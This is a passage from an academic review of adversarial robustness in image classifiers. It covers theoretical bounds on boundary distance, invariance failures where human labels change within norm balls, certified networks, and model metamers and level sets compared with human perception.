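Predicted and measured distances agree less closely for individual images. One ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of copies of a panda image with added noise of σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle", which predicts a boundary with that class 0.246 away. A search for a "miniature poodle" found one at 0.189, but a search for any wrong class found an "indri" at only 0.024.

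### Bounds that hold for every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replace the sphere with a model of how images arise. They assume that a generator g turns a list z of m independent standard normal numbers into an image, and that g is smooth. In the simplest version, moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. If no class covers more than half of the generated images, then for any classifier at all:

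share of images with another class within η ≥ 1 − √(π/2) e^(−η²/(2L²))

The classifier divides the space of lists z into regions, and the isoperimetric inequality implies that most lists are a short step from another region. The generator turns this step into a small change to the image. For η = 2L, at least 83% of images are within a distance η of another region. If the images are scaled to have a typical length of √m and L is 1, that distance is about 20% of an image's length when m is 100, and 2% when m is 10,000.

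The changed image is also an output of the generator, so it may show a different object. The theorem limits the distance to another class whether or not the new label is a mistake. Fawzi and colleagues also prove a version for generators that only approximate the real images. This version bounds the average distance to another class and adds a term for how far the generated images would have to move to match the real ones.

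Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, make no assumption about where photographs lie. They count all the images that a file of a given size can store, and consider any class that contains at least one of them but no more than half. For any c > 0 and any p-norm, fewer than a share 2e^(−2c²) of the images in that class are farther than this from another class:

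(2 + c√d)^(1/max(p, 1))

For images with 150,528 numbers, setting the exempt share at 1% gives c = 1.63. In ℓ0, more than 99% of the images in the class then change label if someone changes at most 633 well-chosen numbers, about 0.4% of the total. In ℓ2, a second theorem gives a distance of 6.3 for 8-bit images, while two random images are about 159 apart. As p grows, the bound approaches 1, the full brightness range, so it is useless for ℓ∞.

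Dai and Gifford also show that no universal bound can be much tighter in its dependence on image size. A classifier that labels an image by whether its pixel values sum to less than the midpoint of the possible range comes within a constant factor of the bound.

The theorem shows that nearly all images in the "goose" region are close to its boundary, but it gives every storable image equal weight. Photographs make up such a tiny share of image space that every goose photograph could be in the 1% of the region that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem therefore doesn't show how close any photograph is to the boundary.

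### Do photographs and people escape the bounds?

Fawzi and colleagues used a generator with 100 inputs to compare their bound with distances measured on trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the bound implies that at least a quarter of images have another class within 10% of the image's length. In the measurements, a quarter of images had another class within 0.02% for an ordinary network and within 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The bound is 500 times the first distance and 50 times the second, so it is too large to account for either.

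When the changed image had to remain an output of the generator, the ordinary network's distance to the decision boundary rose from 0.02% to 0.59%. The boundary was therefore close mostly in directions that lead away from realistic images. This fits the explanation in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, where Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), like Tanay and Griffin, attribute adversarial examples to small steps off the thin sheet on which photographs lie.

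Other researchers measured whether image collections are concentrated at all. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for a set that contains a given share of the images but has as few other images as possible within ε. If even the best such set has most images nearby, every classifier with that error rate must be vulnerable. They built their sets for ℓ∞ by covering the dense clusters of images with boxes and taking everything outside. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, used half-spaces and found much better sets. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

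| Error set | Share of images in the set | Share in the set or within ε of it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 12.7% | 53.0% |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, similar error rate | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, lower error rate | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Prescott and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.3% |

A classifier could thus be wrong on 5% of these images and have only another 1% within ε of an error. Concentration does not force the boundary to be close to photographs, at least in this collection and at this ε. But nobody has trained a classifier with this error set, and Prescott and colleagues note that it may not be learnable. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a realistic limit must take the images' labels into account.

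People are the most obvious apparent exception, since they recognise photographs despite small changes. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision is robust, then no smooth generator with very many inputs can describe natural images. Their theorem assumes that different classes are close together in the generator's input space. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) points out that this assumption may fail for a model with a separate generating function for each class, which can leave gaps between the classes.

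Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if nearly all of each class's images lie in a small set and these sets are well separated. In one of their examples, one class is concentrated around a pole of a high-dimensional sphere and the other is spread over the rest, and a single flat boundary separates them robustly. The earlier theorems still hold, but their bounds become vacuous because they depend on the images being spread out. The proof does not provide a general way to find the robust classifier.

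Dai and Gifford reply that the bound applies to people too. A person who labels pictures on a screen, together with a computer that repeats the person's earlier answer whenever a picture reappears, is a classifier of all storable images. If the person leaves at least half of those images unlabelled because they look like static, the bound applies to the labelled ones. Their example of a small change that matters to people is a line drawing of a parachute, whose thin outline alters few pixels but adds a parachute to a photograph, or even to static.

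This resolves the alleged contradiction, but it does not imply that people are as fragile as networks. The line drawing is easy to see, and Dai and Gifford concede that it can be large in ℓ2. Their ℓ2 limit of 6.3 is 27 times the distance of 0.23 in the noise example. Human vision can satisfy the bound even if its boundaries are much farther from photographs than a network's are.

### Volume, shape and content

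The size of a region can mean its share of the photographs or its share of the image cube, and a short distance from an image to the region determines neither. In MNIST, the top-left pixel is almost always black. The set of images in which that pixel is brighter than 0.1 is about 0.1 away from nearly every digit and fills 90% of the cube, but it contains almost no digits. A ball of radius 0.01 could be just as close to a given digit and fill almost none of the cube.

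Gilmer and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they measured two half-spaces in MNIST. One, along the direction in which the digits vary most, contained 1% of them and was on average 6.59 away. The other, along a direction with little variation, contained only 0.01% but was 78 times nearer, at 0.084. By comparison, an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

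Adversarial training can move the nearest boundary farther from an image while reducing the share of larger random perturbations that stay in the correct region. Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists small ℓ∞ changes much better than an ordinary network. Under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, which extends beyond those small changes, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network.

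A short distance to the boundary also reveals little about a region's shape. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network on the spheres. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, so they could check each of the 500 axes exactly. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones, and its estimated error rate was 10^−11 or less. Yet at least 325 of the axes were too long or too short to separate the spheres, faults that cancelled out on a typical point. Two-dimensional cross-sections of the main network could also mislead. In random cross-sections, the boundary was close to the ideal circle between the spheres, but in a cross-section through two adversarial directions, the network mislabelled the entire outer circle.

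The nearest boundary point identifies one neighbouring class but not what else the region contains. The main network confidently classified some points as belonging to the inner sphere even though they were more than 2 from the centre, while every training point was at a distance of 1 or 1.3. A search that stops at the first error, typically 0.18 from its starting point, never reaches those points.

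## When the human label changes inside the norm ball

Researchers who use norm-bounded searches assume that the oracle label is the same throughout the ball. Tramèr and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST digits by looking for invariance failures, in which the oracle label changes but the classifier's label stays the same. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained classifiers to resist large norm-bounded changes.

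### Redrawing a digit within a limit

The automated search starts from a test digit, say an 8, and looks for the closest match among training digits from all other classes, without using a classifier. It rotates each training digit by up to 20 degrees, shifts it by up to 6 pixels in the 28×28 image, shears it by up to 20%, and resizes it by up to 50%, then keeps the version closest to the 8. These changes should not affect which digit people see, so the result might be a recognisable 3 that overlaps the 8 as closely as possible.

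Under an ℓ0 limit, the program marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range and groups them into clusters. It then copies each combination of clusters into the 8 to make a candidate image. In one example, only one of three clusters matters for turning the 8 into a 3. A generative network trained on digits scores how well each candidate fits the new class, so people don't have to inspect them all. Successful changes altered 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the program moves each pixel towards the aligned target by up to ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

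Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters gave the digit the same new label.

| Limit on the change | Automated | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Carelessness cannot explain these rates, because every rater gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. But the 70% threshold does not fit the ℓ0 result. Tramèr and colleagues report 55 digits with a new agreed label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 digits when there were only 100. An earlier version of the study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), reports 48 changed labels at that threshold for ℓ0 and 14 for ℓ∞ at 0.3.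 The higher figures, 55 and 21, probably count every digit whose most common label was new.

The success rate also depends heavily on how the changes are found. At ε = 0.4, changes made by hand worked more than twice as often as automated ones, so the automated rate greatly understates how many norm balls contain an image that people would label as a different digit.

Tramèr and colleagues next ran several classifiers on the automatically generated images whose human label had changed. At ε = 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new human label to 7 of the 21 images (33%), while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues gave it to none. The sample is small, and the ordinary network in the 2019 version also scored 0%. A better comparison uses networks of one design, adversarially trained at different values of ε. Networks trained at larger ε matched the new human labels less often.

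This insensitivity extended beyond the training ball. Networks trained at ε = 0.2 did worse than an ordinary network on invariance examples at 0.3 and above. Resistance to adversarial examples mostly did not extend beyond the ball. A network trained at 0.3 kept the original label on 92% of attacked digits at 0.3 but on only 7% at 0.4.

Jacobsen and colleagues give an example of a classifier that resists small perturbations but misses some that change the human label. It first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and all others black. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so changing them by 0.4 rarely affects the result. But a faint stroke can make a 1 look like a 4 to people and then disappear in the conversion, so the rest of the classifier receives the same input for both digits.

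### A correct proof about the wrong label

Zhang and colleagues had trained an MNIST network with a certificate, a mathematical proof that its label is constant throughout a ball. For 87% of test digits x with label y, they proved that:

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4

Here f(x′) is the label that the network gives to x′. Researchers usually describe such a result as 87% accuracy under any attack of that size, but accuracy requires f(x′) to equal O(x′), the oracle label of the altered image, and the proof shows only that f(x′) = y. The two conditions are equivalent only if O(x′) = y everywhere in the ball.

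On the 100 automated images at ε = 0.4, the network's label matched the original digit's label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made images, it matched the human label 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. A program that always repeated the original label would also match the human label on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the hand-made ones, since people saw a new digit in the other 37% and 88%.

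The proof is correct, and it places the whole certified ball inside one decision region. Raters saw a different digit in some of the ball's images, so the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies them. Anyone who finds such an image has found an invariance failure without running the network. The result depends very little on the search method, because a better search could only find more of these images.

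### Why no single radius avoids both failures

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between distance and meaning. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images with the same oracle label are closer to x than any image with a different one:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

Any other distance has distance-oracle misalignment. The smallest change that makes people assign x to another class has length ε\*(x) and produces an image x₂. If the distance is misaligned at x, some image x₁ that people label like x is at least as far from x as x₂ is. When ε is smaller than ε\*(x), the ball does not reach x₁, so a network that is robust in the ball may still mislabel x₁. When ε is larger, the ball contains x₂, and a robust network must mislabel x₂.

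The two-pixel images show how easily misalignment arises. Suppose people label each image by its brighter side, so (0.6, 0.4) is "brighter left". The nearest "brighter right" images are just over 0.14 away in ℓ2, while (1, 0) is 0.57 away and still "brighter left". A guarantee over a ball of radius 0.1 around (0.6, 0.4) doesn't cover (1, 0). A ball of radius 0.2 includes (0.48, 0.52), which people would call "brighter right".

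A classifier that compares the two pixels is still correct on every image in this example. The argument therefore shows only that robustness within a fixed radius cannot rule out both failures, not that every classifier must fail in one way or the other. ε\* also varies between images. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits much easier to turn into each other than others, so an ε that is safe for every digit has to be small enough for the easiest pair.

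Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, a classifier can store one example of each class and give any new image the label of the nearest example. This classifier never errs, because the nearest example is by definition from the correct class. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels.

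### Features that are too robust

The certified network ignored changes that alter the human label without doing badly on ordinary test digits. One reason is that MNIST contains few borderline images. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so a network can assign the same label throughout a large norm ball without contradicting any training example. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the data must also contain features that predict the label and survive large changes but have little to do with what people look at. The number of bright pixels may be one such feature. In MNIST it is fairly predictive of whether a digit is an 8, even though the two should have little to do with each other, and ℓ∞ changes of 0.4 hardly affect it.

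They make the idea precise with an artificial task. The true class z is −1 or +1, and each input has these features:

x₁ = z/2

x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise

x₃, …, x_{d+2} = normal values with mean z/√d and variance k

The oracle label is the sign of x₁. In the world, k is large, say 100, so x₂ matches z only 50.5% of the time. Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual examples, and the model represents this removal with a k just above 1. At k = 1.02, x₂ matches z 99% of the time.

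A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is then about 99% accurate on the cleaned data, and no ℓ∞ change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the oracle label, so an attacker allowed changes of 0.99 can reduce the classifier's agreement with the oracle to zero. The most accurate classifier on the cleaned data is instead too sensitive to small changes. Tramèr and colleagues add a few labelling errors so that x₁ alone does not perfectly predict the label, and this classifier therefore also uses the many weak features. Changing all of them by a small amount proportional to 1/√d is enough to alter its answer. The task shows how both failures can arise from the same dataset, but it does not identify the features that real networks use.

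If the problem comes from features that are predictive only in tidy data, training on less tidy data should help. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits before applying the adversarial change. The resulting networks agreed with human labels more often on the invariance examples, but those trained at large ε still did worse than an ordinary network.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained on both kinds of example directly. They used 500 automated invariance examples, which ten people relabelled because the program's own labels proved unreliable. They then tested each network on 100 adversarial examples at ε = 0.3 and on 100 digits that Tramèr's team had altered by hand:

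| Training | Correct on adversarial examples | Correct on invariance examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds at once | 79% | 71% |

The network trained on both kinds at once was a compromise, and on each test it did worse than the better of the other two networks. Training on one kind and then the other worked less well.

### Photographs

Photographs have the same misalignment. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture using an ℓ2 change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another using a change of 22. Random noise of the same length was invisible. A large change to a few pixels can have the same ℓ2 length as a tiny change to all of them. For example, repainting a 40 by 40 pixel patch, about 3% of a 224 by 224 picture, with a typical change of 0.3 per colour value gives a length of only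 21. Such replacements are therefore possible in any dataset whose pictures contain small objects.

These edits replace an object outright. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, looked for changes spread over the picture that would alter what people see. They used nine broad animal categories, an ordinary ResNet-50, and versions of it adversarially trained with ℓ2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, they used a gradient search to find a change that moved the network either away from the correct category or towards a chosen wrong one. They then showed the pictures to 119 people for a fifth of a second each and asked them to pick one of the nine categories.

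Changes designed on the ordinary network hardly affected people. When an ℓ2 change of 30 was designed on the network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3, about 90% of people's reports no longer named the original category. When the search aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category at the same ℓ2 size had almost no effect. Varying the display time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference, so the short display does not seem to explain the result.

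A perturbation of length 30 is small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. The team also estimates that random noise of length up to 30 doesn't change how people categorise an image. But a perturbation of that length, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about 20 grey levels, which is clearly visible.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) offers a possible reason why only the robust networks were useful guides. It analyses an artificial task with one feature closely tied to the oracle label and many only weakly related to it. Attacks on an ordinary classifier change the weak features, which leaves the oracle label unchanged, whereas attacks on a robust classifier have to change the feature closely tied to that label.

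The network that guided the search by Gaziv and colleagues changed its label along with the human one, so their pictures are not invariance failures of that network. They would be invariance failures of any classifier that held its label constant out to a distance of 30, but the networks in this study were trained at distances of 10 or less. The shortest changes that led people to choose the target category more than 10% of the time had a length of about 9, three times the training limit of the network that produced them. This length is only an upper bound on the distance to a change of human label, since a network that resembled human vision more closely might find shorter changes.

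On smaller images, perturbations within the usual ε can already change the label people give. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 73.71% of test images under a standard set of attacks at ε = 8/255. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The researchers called an image invalid if no person confidently gave it the original label and fewer than two of the four raters gave it that label at all. They found 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and most of the others showed no clear object.

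Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from this that people would score about 90% on the full attacked test set, assuming they would correctly label every image that the network did. Extrapolating from many training runs, they estimate that networks can also reach at most about 90%. All three raters belonged to the research team, and 32-by-32-pixel images are sometimes hard to read even without an attack. The raters did, however, score 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean originals. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not people, so some of the balls around the other 7,371 images may contain pictures that people would label differently, but nobody has looked for them.

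People can disagree about an image's label, although these studies treat the oracle label as a single answer. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports 123,000 judgements by 246 people of 19,952 generated digits for which a network's scores for two classes, such as 3 and 5, are nearly tied. The aim was to build a dataset of images that people label differently. For images like these, the point at which the human label changes depends on who is asked and how much agreement is required.

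### Is a certificate still worth having?

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that it is, because a certificate covers every attack within the limit, while a defence tested only against known attacks may fail against a new one. They regard ℓp robustness as a minimum requirement, and note that its methods extend to some other changes, such as rotations up to a set angle. They also argue that nobody can specify similarity of meaning formally enough to certify it. Using a second network to judge similarity would not help, because an attacker could fool both networks together. The equivalence between an aligned distance and a perfect classifier supports their argument, since waiting for the right distance would mean waiting for a solution to the whole classification task.

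Mangal and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the true label is constant within ε of every natural image. Under that assumption, the share of images that a network labels both correctly and certifiably is a lower bound on its accuracy under any attack within ε. The proof needs the assumption to replace the true label of the altered image, O(x + δ), with that of the original, O(x). They consider the assumption mild, citing Yang and colleagues' finding that photographs of different classes are far apart. But that finding does not cover altered images, and on MNIST at ε = 0.4 the assumption fails for most of the digits altered by hand.

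The strength of their case therefore depends on the radius. Mangal and colleagues use an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, to track progress in certified networks. For large photographs, that is about one-sixtieth the size of the changes that began to sway people in the study by Gaziv and colleagues, so the condition is very plausible and the certificate is valuable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the condition appears to fail for at least several per cent of images.

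Certificates issued while a network is in use should be interpreted with the same caution. Mangal and colleagues propose that the network should answer only if it can prove that its label is constant around each input image. This guarantees that its answer is the one it would have given before any tampering within the limit. If someone has redrawn a 3 as a 5 within that limit, the network may therefore certify the answer "3".

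Mangal and colleagues also cite evidence that ℓp robustness brings wider benefits, such as better performance on unfamiliar kinds of image. But a robust network may still disagree with people about labels. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four ImageNet networks disagree. All four had been adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Sixty people chose between the two networks' labels. On the images that targeted it, each network matched individual people's choices 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority choice of the other raters matched them at least 85% of the time.

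The average had to be 50%, because whenever two networks give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them matches the person. One of the four networks could still have stood out, but none did. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They matched individual people 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time, and the networks that best resisted attacks were no closer to people than the rest. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's labels only within small balls around natural images, and nothing constrained most of their generated images to lie in one.

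## Different images with the same model response

Without a distance limit, any misclassified photograph counts as an invariance failure. Researchers learn more when they fix more of the model's response than the label, such as every class score or a whole layer's activity, and see how much the picture can change.

An image of 150,528 numbers can normally vary in about 149,500 independent directions while its 1,000 class scores stay fixed, so large level sets (sets of images with the same scores) are unavoidable. They are also desirable, since a goose in a new pose should get much the same response. They become a fault where they contain images that people would label differently.

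### Recombining two images in an invertible network

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that can run backwards. Each block of such a network splits its input numbers into two halves, a and b. It keeps a and changes b by amounts that it calculates from a:

a′ = a

b′ = s(a) · b + t(a)

Because the output still contains a, a program can recompute s(a) and t(a), then recover b by subtracting t(a) from the rest of the output and dividing by s(a). The functions s and t can be complicated networks because this process doesn't require inverting them. A chain of these blocks turns d pixel values into d output numbers without losing information.

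The first C outputs, z_s, are the class scores, one per class. The other d − C outputs, z_n, don't affect the label. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to those of two ordinary networks, ResNet-18 (30.4%) and VGG-19 (28.7%).

To make a new image, the team took the scores of one picture and the leftover numbers z̃_n of another, and ran the network F backwards:

x_met = F⁻¹(z_s, z̃_n)

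The resulting image has exactly the same score as the first picture for every class, so it lies in all 1,000 of that picture's level sets.

The two-pixel classifier can illustrate the step if the score is the difference x₁ − x₂, which determines its confidence, and the leftover is the sum x₁ + x₂. The image (0.9, 0.3) has a difference of 0.6, and (0.3, 0.5) has a sum of 0.8. The only image with that difference and that sum is (0.7, 0.1). It is as dark overall as the second image, but the classifier's confidence in "brighter left" is 0.92, the same as for the first.

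In this example, the new image is still brighter on the left. On ImageNet, the new images looked fairly natural and resembled the picture that had supplied the leftovers, while all 1,000 confidences stayed the same as the other picture's. Jacobsen and colleagues could combine the content of almost any image with any set of scores, and they found the same with handwritten digits.

They also tested the method on the two-sphere task of Gilmer and colleagues, using 100 dimensions and radii of 1 and 10. The network classified the points with 100% accuracy. Yet in a plane through a point and its recombined partner, any point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

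The leftovers evidently contain much of the information that identifies an object. On MNIST, a classifier trained only on the leftovers was more accurate than the original scores. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for putting information about the label into its scores but does not penalise it for ignoring further evidence. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the leftovers, and train the main network to make that impossible. After this training, changing a digit's leftovers altered its style but not which digit it was.

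A further test used digits with an extra pixel whose position revealed the class during training. When the researchers removed that pixel, the invertible network's error rate was 57% after the usual training and 35% after the new training. The new training therefore reduced the network's reliance on the pixel but did not eliminate it.

Ordinary networks do not allow exact recombination because they have no inverse. A ReLU turns every negative number into zero, and subsampling discards some values, so many inputs can lead to the same output. For ResNet-152, Jacobsen and colleagues instead searched for an image with the desired scores, using gradients to reduce the squared difference between two images' scores, and obtained the same kind of mismatch. The scores agreed only approximately, but the result makes it unlikely that the problem is limited to invertible networks.

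Running a network backwards has its own limitation, because the formula does not keep pixel values between 0 and 1. In the two-pixel example, a difference of 0.6 and a sum of 0.4 give (0.5, −0.1), and no image file can store the negative value.

### Metamers built from noise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the approximate method to one layer after another. They recorded the activations A that a photograph produced in a chosen layer. Then they started from faint noise on a grey background and adjusted its pixels for 24,000 steps to reduce the mismatch with the new image's activations, A′:

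‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

Two images are exact metamers at a layer if they produce the same activations there. They are then also metamers at every later layer and get the same class scores, because the later layers receive only that layer's output. Images that match at a later layer may differ at an earlier one, so the set of an image's metamers can grow with depth but cannot shrink.

The team kept an image only if the network gave it the original label and its activations matched the photograph's more closely, on three measures, than those of randomly paired training images matched each other. People then saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by noise, and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They categorized ordinary photographs correctly at least about 89% of the time.

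For ten standard networks, five of them trained on especially large datasets, people's accuracy at recognising the metamers fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last. The networks still recognised the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like static, and people's wrong answers followed no detectable pattern. The decline was similar in four networks trained without labels. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier for people to recognise.

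In all five adversarially trained networks that the team first tested, people recognised the metamers significantly more often than those of the matching standard network, though late-layer metamers were still less recognisable than photographs. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not produce this improvement.

However, more robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. One smoothed its signals before subsampling them, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. Both resisted adversarial attacks equally well, but people recognised the smoothed version's metamers much more often.

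A network that resists small changes to an image can still respond in the same way to a distant image that people cannot recognise.

### Pushing the image away from its reference

The search for a metamer stops caring about the photograph once the activations match. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, introduced a search that also tries to get as far from the reference image as possible. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, has two goals:

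maximise ‖aₖ(x) − aₖ(x_ref)‖₂

minimise |u(x) − u(x_ref)|

Here aₖ is the list of activations in layer k, or the pixels, and u is the response of one unit in a later layer. In the main experiments, u is the score for one class.

The method needs only the units' responses, not gradients, so it could in principle also work with neurons recorded in a living brain. A generative network turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, 50 at a time. The program ranks one picture above another if it is better on one goal and no worse on the other. It uses the best 30% to choose where to sample the next 50 lists, and repeats this for up to 500 rounds.

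The researchers first applied the method to 77 class scores of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained in ℓ2. For each score, the reference was an artificial image that produced a very high value. Stretching in pixel space led to images at an average ℓ2 distance of 271 from their references, almost twice the typical distance of 143 between two photographs from the same category. The largest possible distance between images of this size is 388.

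The score fell by 34% on average, so the response was not exactly constant. Most of the final scores were still in the top 0.1% of scores for natural images, so the resulting images are closer to members of a superlevel set of the score than of a level set. The method also does not constrain the other 999 scores, and if one of them exceeds the chosen score, the image leaves the decision region.

When the team stretched the image in pixel space, mostly its brightness and contrast changed; when they stretched it in a middle layer, mostly its texture and colour changed; and when they stretched it in a deep layer, mostly the pose or number of objects changed.

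For the human test, the team stretched reference photographs from 12 categories at all three levels, for a standard ResNet-50 and the adversarially trained one. Twenty-five people saw each picture for 0.05 seconds and chose among the 12 categories. They recognised images from the adversarially trained network more often overall, but they recognised those images less often as the stretched layer got deeper. For the standard network, they recognised images stretched in the deep layer more often than those stretched at the other two levels.

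The second trend is the opposite of what Feather and colleagues found with metamers. To compare the methods directly, Tausani and colleagues made metamers from the same photographs and showed both kinds of image to six adversarially trained networks, whose answers to the stretched images had closely followed people's:

| ResNet-50 and layer | Metamers recognised | Stretched images recognised | Distance of metamers from reference | Distance of stretched images from reference | Distance between photographs of one category |
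|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, pixels | 98.9% | 22.4% | 0.8 | 281 | 143 |
| Standard, middle | 88.3% | 25.6% | 978 | 1,935 | 1,478 |
| Standard, deep | 12.1% | 63.6% | 357 | 858 | 385 |
| Adversarially trained, pixels | 98.9% | 93.6% | 0.8 | 282 | 142 |
| Adversarially trained, middle | 98.5% | 85.7% | 6 | 372 | 201 |
| Adversarially trained, deep | 99.0% | 88.8% | 8 | 406 | 239 |

The distances are measured in the layer named in each row, so they are comparable only within a row. Metamers are always much closer to the reference photograph, as expected, since they are made to match it in that layer. A metamer of a deep layer can still be far from the photograph in pixels.

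The standard network's deep-layer metamers matched their references poorly, which makes the comparison less clean. Their distance from the references was 357, hardly less than the distance between two photographs of the same category. The poor match may account for some of the 12.1%, but it cannot account for the whole effect, because people were also near chance on Feather and colleagues' late-layer metamers, whose activations generally matched well.

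The two methods differ in other ways besides distance. Stretch-and-Squeeze preserves one score, while a metamer preserves a whole layer, and the generator in Stretch-and-Squeeze tends to produce images that resemble photographs. The generator could explain the higher recognition of the standard network's deep-layer images, but the experiment does not separate its effect from those of the other differences.

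### How much of an invariance belongs to one model?

Feather and colleagues found that other networks generally did not recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, as they should if the metamers reflected something that all networks learn from photographs. Across many networks and layers, people and other networks failed to recognise the same metamers. Other networks were better at recognising metamers from adversarially trained networks. The team concludes that standard networks have many invariances of their own, and that adversarial training removes some of them.

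Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, followed this up by matching the responses of several networks at once. Their program reduces the mismatch in one network for ten steps, then in the next for ten, and keeps rotating through the networks for 40,000 steps. A perfect result would be a metamer for every network.

With four standard convolutional networks, the images remained recognisable even when the team matched layers 80% of the way through each network. At this depth, the networks used to evaluate them had an average accuracy of 42%, whereas most earlier experiments had stayed below 20%. Accuracy varied widely between the evaluating networks, and the team did not run a controlled test with people.

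The improvement fits the idea that matching several networks removes individual quirks. Four layers also record more about the photograph than one does, which might explain part of the improvement. It cannot explain all of it, because a set of four vision transformers, which compare patches across the entire picture, produced images that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks often misclassified them. Some invariances therefore seem to belong to a type of architecture rather than to a single network.

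Tausani and colleagues repeated their experiment with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained in ℓ∞. Other ℓ∞-trained networks recognised its stretched images at least as well when the stretching was in deeper layers, whereas people in the ℓ2 experiment did worse with deeper layers. Agreement between networks trained in the same way can therefore overstate how widely an invariance is shared.

### Level sets of single units

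Fixing the activation of a single unit puts only one constraint on an image, so the unit's level sets are even larger. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, studied these sets using an image generator with 4,096 input numbers. Among the images it produces, one unit's level set normally has 4,095 dimensions.

The researchers began with neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, using recordings from their earlier study, *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream* (2022). In that study, neurons had smooth, bell-shaped responses around a preferred image. For each recording site, a search had found an image that produced strong firing. The researchers varied that image along two coordinates and drew contour lines of equal response. For one neuron, the contour at 80% of the maximum response was a closed loop along which a round object changed hue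 but kept roughly the same shape. Many other loops had no simple description.

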